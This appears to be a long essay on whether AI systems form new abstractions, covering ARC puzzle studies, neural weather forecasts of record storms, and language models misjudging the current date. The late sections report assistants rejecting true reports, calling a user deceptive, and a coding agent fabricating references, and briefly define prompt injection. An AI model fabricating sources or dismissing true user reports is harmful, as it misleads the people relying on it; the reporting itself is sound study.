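Suppose a puzzle has two examples, each turning a row of cells into a single cell. The row blue, blue, red, blue, blue becomes red. The row green, green, green, yellow, green, green, green becomes yellow. The intended rule is "give the middle colour", but "give the rarest colour" fits both examples too. A model that reads the rows as numbers, 1 1 2 1 1 and 3 3 3 4 3 3 3, could also find the rule "give the largest number", which nobody would find by looking at the picture.

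If the test row is red, red, yellow, red, red, all three rules give yellow, so the score can't show which one was used. If the row is yellow, red, red, red, red, the intended rule gives red, but the two surface rules still give yellow.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) collected many cases in which a surface rule gave the right answer. For a puzzle about the middle colour, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 produced the rule of listing the colours that occur least often, sorting them by number and returning the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one.

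### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, an easier set of puzzles that Moskvichev and others published in 2023. Its 480 test grids cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Early language models did badly on it. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports 25 per cent accuracy for GPT-4 and 91 per cent for people.

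The newer study tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which reason at length before answering. Vafa and colleagues also tried these three models on orbits. Each model had to give a rule in words along with the completed grid. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into intended, unintended (fitting the examples but missing the idea) and incorrect (not fitting the examples). For comparison, they used answers and rules that online participants had given in Moskvichev's study, where the puzzles appeared as pictures.

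The table gives the results when the models used a medium amount of reasoning and could run Python code. The third column covers puzzles shown to the models as text and to people as pictures.

| Solver | Right grids, text | Right grids, images | Right grids that came with an unintended or incorrect rule | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% | 23.5% |
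| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | about 7% | not comparable |

The human accuracy of 73 per cent counts only first attempts, which is probably why it is lower than the earlier 91 per cent. By this measure, o3 was slightly more accurate than people when the puzzles were given as text, but its correct answers came with the intended rule less often than theirs did.

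The size of that gap is uncertain, partly because about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for right answers were too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended, the human figure would be about 26 per cent, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true figure could well be higher than 7 per cent. Classifying the rules also took judgement. When four team members independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 85 per cent of the time on average.

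People also had the advantage of seeing pictures. People shown only rows of digits might use the digits too, and Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that earlier work took high scores on the text version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that their results undermine this inference whatever people would do with digits. This reply seems right, but it means the study is better evidence about what the scores mean than about how people and models differ.

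### What the surface rules were like

Some surface rules used the numbers that encode the colours. For a puzzle about "above and below", o3's rule was to find each cell with the largest number and overwrite the cells of the other colour above it. In both examples, the stray colour happened to have the larger number.

Other rules replaced a concept with something that usually goes along with it. In one puzzle, the solver must identify the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude's rule chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works because a shape under others has cells missing. The rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so no score on that puzzle could have revealed the flaw. It would fail on a grid where the bottom shape was mostly uncovered and the shape above it was thin or hollow.

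The line between a surface rule and the real concept is not always sharp. For a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini's rule turned a magenta cell black if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Being connected to the edge is close to how a mathematician would define "outside". But the rule applies to single cells instead of whole objects. If a 3×3 magenta block were outside, the rule would turn its outer cells black but leave the centre cell magenta, because that cell touches only magenta cells.

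### Right rules with wrong grids

With images, by contrast, accuracy understated the models' ability to abstract. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, about four times as often in Gemini's case. Their grids often had the wrong dimensions, a misplaced object or a mixed-up colour number. The researchers found visual errors of this kind in 49 per cent of o3's answers and 77 per cent of Gemini's. Gemini's accuracy of 5.8 per cent therefore mainly reflected its visual ability rather than its ability to abstract.

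The models also found fewer good rules with images than with text, so misreading the examples must have hurt the search for a rule as well. Running image-processing code helped o3 a great deal, and without it o3 got only 5.6 per cent of the grids right.

### Whether the stated rule produced the answer

All of this assumes that the rule a model writes down is the one it used to produce its grid. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described its grid. On the text puzzles, it did in 98 per cent of o3's answers, about 94 per cent of Gemini's and 92 per cent of Claude's.

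This makes it unlikely that the rules were unrelated to the answers, but the check doesn't show which of two rules a model used when both lead to the same grid. In the row puzzle, a model could find yellow by looking at the middle but write that yellow is the rarest colour, and the written rule would still match the grid. The same problem affects every right answer with an unintended rule, because the intended rule leads to the same grid. The check is therefore least informative for the answers counted in the 27 per cent.

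Wrong answers reveal more than correct ones about which rule a model used. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest shapes, using the colour numbers to break ties, which fitted the examples but gave the wrong test grid. When a wrong grid matches what a stated surface rule would produce, the model very probably used that rule or an equivalent one.

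Researchers could test this directly by giving the model more grids on which the stated rule and the intended rule produce different outputs. They could also edit the stated rule before the model produces its grid and see whether the grid changes, much as Geiger and colleagues overwrote a network's internal values.

The rule a model states for a puzzle can also change from run to run. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test grids. The overall shares of each kind of rule hardly changed, but the rule fell in the same class all three times on only about 55 per cent of the grids. The same model can apparently interpret a puzzle in terms of objects on one run and colour numbers on the next.

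In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 100 new puzzles for each of the 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle instead of three, and tested models with public weights on them. The best model completed 63 per cent of the grids, but every model completed all ten grids for fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If the best model completed either all or none of the grids in each puzzle, its share of fully completed puzzles would also be about 63 per cent. If its errors were random, that share would be about 1 per cent. The models therefore seem to have some rules that work every time and many that work on only some grids or that they apply unreliably.

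Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' activations across puzzles. The puzzles clustered mainly by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, and much less by concepts such as inside and outside. An internal variable for "move the object" used across many puzzles would be a good candidate for an abstraction, though clustering alone doesn't show that a model uses one. The finding fits several of the surface rules above. Gemini correctly removed two shapes and o3 correctly overwrote cells, but both chose their targets by the wrong property.

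### Games without instructions

Chollet's original puzzles and a harder set from 2025, ARC-AGI-2, no longer challenge the strongest models. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmarks, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on the original set and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

These scores are weak evidence of whether a model can form a new frame, because its training data may have included very similar puzzles. A company can use a model to write millions of them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. It cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's colour code correctly in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

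The foundation therefore released a different kind of test in March 2026, also named ARC-AGI-3. It consists of 135 small games, most of them private. The player sees a grid of 64×64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to work out what the keys do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. Later levels combine mechanics introduced in earlier ones.

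Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs. For each level it is

S = (h/a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is roughly the median among people who completed the level, with a cap on the credit for beating them. If people need 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25 per cent and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. One that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as people scores only 25. A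 low score can therefore hide a fair amount of understanding.

### From under 1 per cent to nearly 100

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best leading model scored 0.5 per cent. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games to find out why. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, on the theory that a click teleported the active character. The theory was wrong, but the level was easy enough to finish with it. The second level required the player to match shapes and push things, and the model never recovered. Like the row yellow, red, red, red, red, the second level was the first case in which the wrong rule and the right one led to different results.

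The models also kept mistaking the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Breakout and Pong, and wasted actions following the rules of those games. Models make a similar mistake with well-known word puzzles when one premise has changed.

Some of the low scores had less to do with finding rules than with how the test was set up. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the model could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

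Vision and spatial reasoning may have mattered too. When *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five of the games as short text strings, people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. But some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, so the text versions were not exact copies.

ARC Prize now reports results for two set-ups. In the Standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations, as OpenAI had wanted. The Standard scores below for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results. The other figures come from ARC Prize.

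| Model | Standard set-up | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. Skill at the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles doesn't guarantee success on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

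### Forming a frame during a game

A model that finishes an unfamiliar game in so few actions must have found some description of the game that predicts what its actions will do, rather than trying moves at random. The levels also get harder in ways that expose many accidental theories, like the one about teleporting.

GPT-6 Astra's notes illustrate these descriptions. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms that it named after their colour numbers. The input contains only the colours of cells, so the model introduced the mechanisms and their lengths as variables. In the Standard set-up, the notes are also much better evidence than the rules in the ConceptARC study, because the model loses its earlier reasoning and has to rely on what it wrote down. However, the best scores come from the set-up that preserves the model's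 reasoning but hides it from outsiders.

In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code. In a maze game, it started with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat, and then built a model of patrolling guards. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. GPT-6 Astra added new kinds of objects and relations to its description of the game as it played, rather than adjusting values in a fixed description. This comes closest, among the evidence from ARC-AGI-3, to a new framing formed during a task.

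However, the frame is new only for that game. The designers allowed only basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and agents with goals, and guards, mazes and levers appear many times in a large language model's training data. Choosing the right concepts and combining them quickly is a real ability, and the models of early 2026 mostly lacked it. In Boden's terms it is still exploration, because the games never require a concept that the model couldn't already express.

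Training may also have supplied more than the basic ideas. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public, scored 30.2 per cent in July, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less when Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, which means it was recalling a frame rather than forming one. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor.

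Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak result could be an isolated setback, and that the older model had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that the gains on Witness were broader than they first seemed, though still far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Near-perfect scores on the private games show that later models can handle games they have never seen. Only the companies could work out how different those games were from anything in the training data.

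ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and it does not regard GPT-6 Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

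## Weather forecasts for storms stronger than any in the training data

ARC Prize has to design games that are new to every model. Weather provides such tests naturally, because storms and heatwaves sometimes exceed everything on record. These are also the events for which people most need good forecasts.

For over half a century, forecasters have relied on numerical models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion. A computer divides the atmosphere into a grid, estimates the current state of each cell from observations, and uses the equations to calculate the state a short time later. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the time of the forecast. These models can only approximate processes smaller than a grid cell, such as individual thunderclouds, but their equations apply to record storms as much as to ordinary ones.

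A neural weather model learns the step from one state to the next from examples:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x(t) is the state of the global atmosphere at time t, M is the network and θ is its weights. The training examples usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of decades of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. To forecast five days ahead, the network takes 20 six-hour steps, using the output of each step as the input to the next.

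Most of these networks contain no equations of motion, but they depend on physics indirectly. ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that neural models also rely on physics-based models for their starting conditions, so their forecasts would get worse if those models did.

### Forecast scores

Neural models now beat the best numerical ones on most standard measures. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) review 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and give two well-known results. GraphCast, a 2023 network from Google DeepMind, beat the European Centre's high-resolution forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. GenCast, a later network, produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. It beat the Centre's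 own ensemble on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures.

WeatherNext 2, a newer Google model, also produces ensembles. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested its forecasts of temperature over land in 2022. On a standard score for probabilistic forecasts, its three-day forecasts had 25 per cent less error than the physics ensemble's.

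### Training a network without strong cyclones

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network can learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that it is missing from the record. Sun and colleagues created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, one of the first neural weather models.

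Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. The researchers removed every global snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly corresponds to cyclones of Category 3 to 5. This removed a quarter of the data from 1979 to 2015. They also prepared a control set, from which they removed the same amount of data but no strong cyclones, and two sets that each lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean.

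They trained five networks on each set, each starting from different random weights, and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. They call these storms Category 5, although ERA5 shows cyclones as weaker than they were. For each storm, each network made 51 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
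|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A quarter removed, all strong cyclones kept | About as good |
| No strong cyclones anywhere in the tropics | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| No strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Every storm there strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | The same for storms there |

Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. Its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained with strong cyclones showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without them showed Lee weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days. People relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm.

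The networks trained without strong cyclones did even worse when a forecast began with a storm whose pressure was already below 988 hPa. They predicted that the storm would weaken towards the strengths in their training data. They were still about as good as the other networks at predicting where storms would go, which depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

These networks' training data still included storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's, but the networks could not transfer what they had learned from those storms to tropical cyclones. The storms outside the tropics get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released as water vapour condenses in rising moist air. Wind and pressure are also related differently in the two kinds of storm.

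The networks did much better at transferring what they had learned about strong cyclones between oceans. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs implicitly contain the location, so a network could have learned separate rules for the Atlantic and the Pacific. It seems instead to have formed an abstraction that groups cyclones by how they behave. But the transfer was incomplete. Networks trained without strong Pacific cyclones matched the fully trained ones on only 3 of 13 Pacific storms. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because about half of the strong cyclones in the data were in the Pacific, so these networks had far fewer to learn from.

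### Why average scores miss the failure

The networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on ordinary weather, both globally and in the tropics, and on Category 1 and 2 cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cyclones of all strengths occupy about 0.5 per cent of the grid points in global simulations. If the squared error at all those points doubled from a typical value, the global average would rise by only 0.5 per cent. Category 5 storms occupy a small fraction of those points, so even a complete failure to forecast them hardly affects the average.

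This matters more as the climate warms, because the weather goes outside the range of the training data more often. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the weather over land in 2020 with monthly local records from 1979 to 2017. It found 162,751 new heat records and 32,991 new cold records, counting each grid cell and time separately. In a stable climate the two numbers should be roughly equal. Climate scientists also expect a larger share of cyclones to be intense as the climate warms.

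An earlier test suggests that neural networks could have trouble forecasting even familiar types of storm in a warmer climate. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) took a storm that hit California in 2017 and simulated it under future conditions with a physics-based model. When two FourCastNet-type networks forecast the same altered storm, almost all of the effect of the warming disappeared from their forecasts within 24 hours.

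### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. The most it had received in GraphCast's training data was 33 mm, but the model forecast over 50 mm five days ahead, which looks like successful extrapolation.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that it was not. Similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had brought as much rain or more, and GraphCast could have learned from those. They call this translocation, and it is the same kind of transfer that FourCastNet achieved between oceans. To test the idea, they fine-tuned GraphCast on data in which similar storms outside Dubai never brought more than 30 mm in 12 hours. The new forecast for Dubai was only slightly above 30 mm, although the winds and pressures were still right.

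The result shows that GraphCast does not treat rain in Dubai separately from rain elsewhere. It's weaker evidence against extrapolation than the cyclone experiment, because the researchers altered the strong examples instead of removing them. The fine-tuning data falsely capped rain from storms of this kind at 30 mm, so even a network that had learned a correct general rule for rainfall would probably have unlearned it.

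### Disputed results on record-breaking weather

Zhang and colleagues tested three neural models, including GraphCast, on the records of 2018 and 2020. The models made smaller errors than the European Centre's high-resolution forecast on most ordinary weather but larger ones on record heat, cold and wind. They usually underestimated record heat, and the error grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the previous record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if their predictions had a soft cap near the local record.

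Two groups replied in October 2026 that this pattern could appear even without a cap. Each of the three models gives a single forecast, which training on squared error makes an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 degrees and a model correctly assigns equal probability to 38 and 42. Its best single forecast is 40, which is 2 degrees too low if the record is broken. If the possibilities are 38 and 44, the best forecast is 41, which is 3 degrees too low if the record is broken. The error grows with the margin over the record, even though the model's probabilities are correct. The European Centre's forecast is a single simulated future, so it doesn't have this tendency towards the average.

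Both groups therefore compared ensembles. Wessel and colleagues found that 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's figure to 9 to 16 per cent, so most of this gap came from a correctable bias. WeatherNext 2 still did better than the corrected ensemble on scores that also count false alarms.

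*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four neural ensembles. Two days ahead, their error scores for record heat were 18 to 34 per cent lower than the physics ensemble's. The advantage grew to between 55 and 62 per cent for temperatures far beyond the record, but such heat occurred in only 28 of the cases compared. Much of the gain came from fewer false predictions of extreme heat. The neural ensembles also did better on cold records, while the results for wind were mixed.

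The choice of reference data can change which model does better. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020 and found that the neural models were better on temperature records when checked against ERA5, but the physics model was better when checked against the European Centre's operational data. On wind records, the physics model had smaller errors with either reference. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that even single neural forecasts contain more information about record-breaking events than physics forecasts do, after the same statistical correction to both.

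I think the replies refute the claim that neural models in general can't forecast records, but they don't overturn the cyclone experiment. A temperature that is a record in one place may be common in another, so a network can often forecast it by translocation, applying what it learned from one place to another, as Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge. None of these tests removed strong events from the training data worldwide.

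### Hybrids and simulated extremes

Giving rare events more weight in training doesn't help with events missing from the data. Researchers can instead produce the missing events with a physics-based model. In rare-event sampling, they run many simulations, stop those heading towards ordinary weather and make slightly altered copies of those heading towards an extreme. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses a fast neural model to guide this selection, while the physics-based model still produces the events.

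Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used gradient descent to find small changes to the starting conditions of a real storm. Hurricane Fiona stayed over the Atlantic as it moved north in 2022, but in the altered simulation it turned west like Hurricane Sandy, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Storms like this could serve as training data if the model simulates storms this strong realistically.

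Some generative networks may be able to go beyond their training data without a physics model. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a network that was trained without the most extreme storms, including Hurricane Harvey, and still generated storms in that range. However, generating a plausible extreme storm is a different task from forecasting that a particular storm will become extreme.

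Hybrid models combine neural networks with physical equations. Some use equations for the large-scale flow and a network for processes too small for the grid. Others use a network to correct or steer a physics-based forecast. Messori and colleagues found that hybrids produce some of the largest and most consistent improvements for extreme weather. But Sun and colleagues warn against assuming that hybrids can handle gray swans before testing them in the same way.

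### Missing dynamics or missing data

The failure on strong cyclones could mean that FourCastNet never learned how cyclones work. It could also mean that it learned this well for the storms it saw but had no data on how stronger ones behave. Sun and colleagues looked for evidence in a physical law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds circling a cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

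where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. At 50 km from the centre and 20 degrees latitude, a wind of 25 metres per second requires the surface to slope by about 1.4 metres per kilometre. A wind of 50 metres per second requires about 5.4. A network that had learned this law from weak cyclones could apply it to strong ones.

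FourCastNet's forecasts violated the law within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not its training data included strong cyclones. The fully trained networks therefore forecast strong cyclones fairly well without obeying the law there, somewhat as the orbit models predicted positions without a law of force. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the failure was the lack of strong examples, and that enforcing the law might not fix it. This seems to explain the difference between the networks, but it also suggests that strong examples let the fully trained networks do well despite missing some of the dynamics.

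Newer models appear to be more physically consistent. Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 forecast cyclone positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025. Its winds were still too weak, but stronger winds went with lower pressure almost as reliably as in the reference data, with a rank correlation of -0.83 against -0.88, even though its training scored each variable separately. The correlation only shows that storms with lower pressure tend to have stronger winds, not whether the winds are the right strength for a given pressure. The weak winds may be partly due to ERA5, which also underestimates them.

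Weak cyclones may also not contain enough information to determine how strong ones behave. In that case, even a network that had learned everything it could from its data would have no reliable basis for forecasting strong cyclones, whereas a physics-based model uses laws established from other evidence. Researchers could investigate this by returning strong cyclones to the training data a few at a time. If a handful were enough to restore good forecasts, the network had probably learned most of the dynamics from weaker storms. If it needed examples at every strength, it was probably interpolating between storms in its training data.

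## Language models when the date or a premise has changed

A weather network only occasionally has to forecast a record storm, but people use a language model almost entirely after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Its weights stay the same while presidents leave office and companies release new products. Unlike with a weather network, though, a user can tell the model about these changes, or it can search for them.

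A model can still fail in three ways when a fact has changed. It may have no information about the change and repeat the old fact. It may be given a true report of the change and treat it as false. Or it may state the new fact but still answer related questions as it did before. Fixing one of these failures can make another worse.

### Where a model's present comes from

A language model has no clock, so it can only infer the date from its prompt or training data. Most text refers to the time of writing as the present.

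*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used verb tense to measure the current year implied by a model's grammar. For prompts such as "In 1960 there", with the year varied, the paper compared the probability that the next word was a past form ("was" or "were") with the probability that it was a present or future form ("is", "are" or "will"). The implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely. In 13 models that had completed only pretraining, it differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average.

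The implied year seems to come from simple word statistics. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned first from a large collection of web text and then from a smaller, better one. In two sizes of the model, the implied year moved from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage to 2023 and 2024 after the second. Counts of how often each year appeared in a sentence with each tense implied 2017 for the first collection and 2023 for the second.

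After pretraining, the smaller OLMo 2 gave answers that averaged 2011 when asked directly what year it was, and they varied by about 15 years from one wording to another. After fine-tuning on example conversations, its answer was always 2023. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in those conversations, its answer was 2223. The year a model gives depends largely on its fine-tuning data, while the year its grammar implies comes from pretraining. Because the two normally agree, they look like a single belief.

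Models also tend to place their own cutoff too early. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists each model's stated cutoff beside the one its developer gives. Claude Sonnet 4's stated cutoff was April 2024, but Anthropic gives January 2025. Claude 3 Opus's was 2021, almost two years too early. This is probably because people keep writing about a month for years afterwards, so training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly. Companies also release a model some months after its cutoff and keep it in service for a long time. A model that took all this into account would estimate that the current date is at least a year after the last events it recalls well.

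### Missing news and rejected news

The EBU (2025), a union of public broadcasters, had journalists check more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. It found major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20 per cent of the answers. RNZ (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The assistants already had the concept of a pope, so this error can be corrected by updating the name, without a new framing.

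A language model can also reject a true report about the date. The day before Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model kept answering that it was 2024 and suggested that Karpathy was trying to mislead it. It accepted the correct year only after a Google search. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) adds that other users then described similar arguments with language models.

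Gemini 2.5 had behaved similarly that spring. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model's replies attributed 2025 dates in a user's files to the computer's clock. In another thread, *Time craziness from the past*, a user sent the model a screenshot of a phone showing the date, and its reply described the date as hypothetical.

Stating the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers can put before a user's first message, didn't solve the problem. Gemini 3's system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer's post, quotes summaries of the model's reasoning while it edited an article about recent AI news. The model treated the date as part of a fictional scenario and believed that GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, was not a real model.

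A post from February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, describes the same behaviour with search switched on. Asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini 3 found current news stories and reasoned that they suggested "alternate reality or satire". It then correctly answered Pete Hegseth. According to the post, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end, so the behaviour mainly wasted effort. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a more serious case, in which a Gemini coding agent offered to add references about a war to a user's website and made up the links. The ordinary Gemini app found real ones.

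These are individual users' stories, and nobody knows how common such episodes were. ChatGPT's denial of a major news event is better documented. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", and Perplexity also denied it. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant answered correctly.

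Wired attributed the errors to the training cutoff. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disagrees, because ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later after searching the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so the search probably made the difference. An automatic system decides whether to search for each question, and it can wrongly leave the model to answer from memory.

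That explains why ChatGPT lacked the news, but not why it was so sure that nothing had happened. If the United States had captured a president before the model's cutoff, its training data would have been full of reports, so having no memory of such an event would be strong evidence against it. Having no memory of an event is not evidence against it if the event would have come after the cutoff. A model that takes its training period for the present will confuse the two cases, and can therefore deny an event that it only lacks information about.

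### When disbelief is reasonable

Gemini's suspicion has some basis, since a model's input contains plenty of fiction, hoaxes and tests. It can also contain prompt injections, texts that an attacker plants to take control of a model, often by making odd claims about its situation. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggests that training against such attacks may have made Gemini suspicious.

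Some tests do give models a false date. *FutureSim* (2026) replays past news to AI agents one day at a time and lets them search only articles dated up to the simulated day. It needed its own news archive because a commercial search service returned information from after that day. One result dated 9 January 2026 named the medallists of an Olympic race held on 8 February. A model that noticed this would be right to doubt the date in its prompt.

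How much doubt is reasonable depends on how much time a model thinks has passed. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that some startling event has happened since the cutoff. If it has, one user in ten mentions it, and if it hasn't, one in a thousand claims it anyway. When a user does report it, the probability that it is true is

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.50

The model should then treat the report as uncertain and search. But if it estimates that its cutoff was only days ago, it might start from 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and the result falls to about 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a sensible way of weighing reports leads a model to keep rejecting them when it has the date wrong.

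This defence works much less well for the date itself. In almost every real conversation the date is later than the cutoff, so a model should expect this. Even in a replay like *FutureSim*, the real date is later than the simulated one, so the possibility of a replay is no reason to think it is still 2024.

A model can also rely too heavily on the text in its prompt. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested six models on 3,629 questions about news events and showed them short passages that supported either the right answer or a made-up one. The standard prompt let a model use both the passage and its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the answer its passage supported.

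| Model | False passage, event before cutoff | False passage, event after cutoff | True passage, event after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | 71.6% | 71.6% |

For events after the cutoff, the models followed false passages about as often as true ones. The false passages read like ordinary news and usually changed a detail. In one, the America First Caucus that two members of Congress tried to form became the "Freedom First Caucus". That change doesn't conflict with a model's training, but a president's capture does. Both here and in the stories about Gemini, whether a model accepts a report seems to depend on how well the report fits what the model learned in training,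 which is an unreliable guide to whether news is true.

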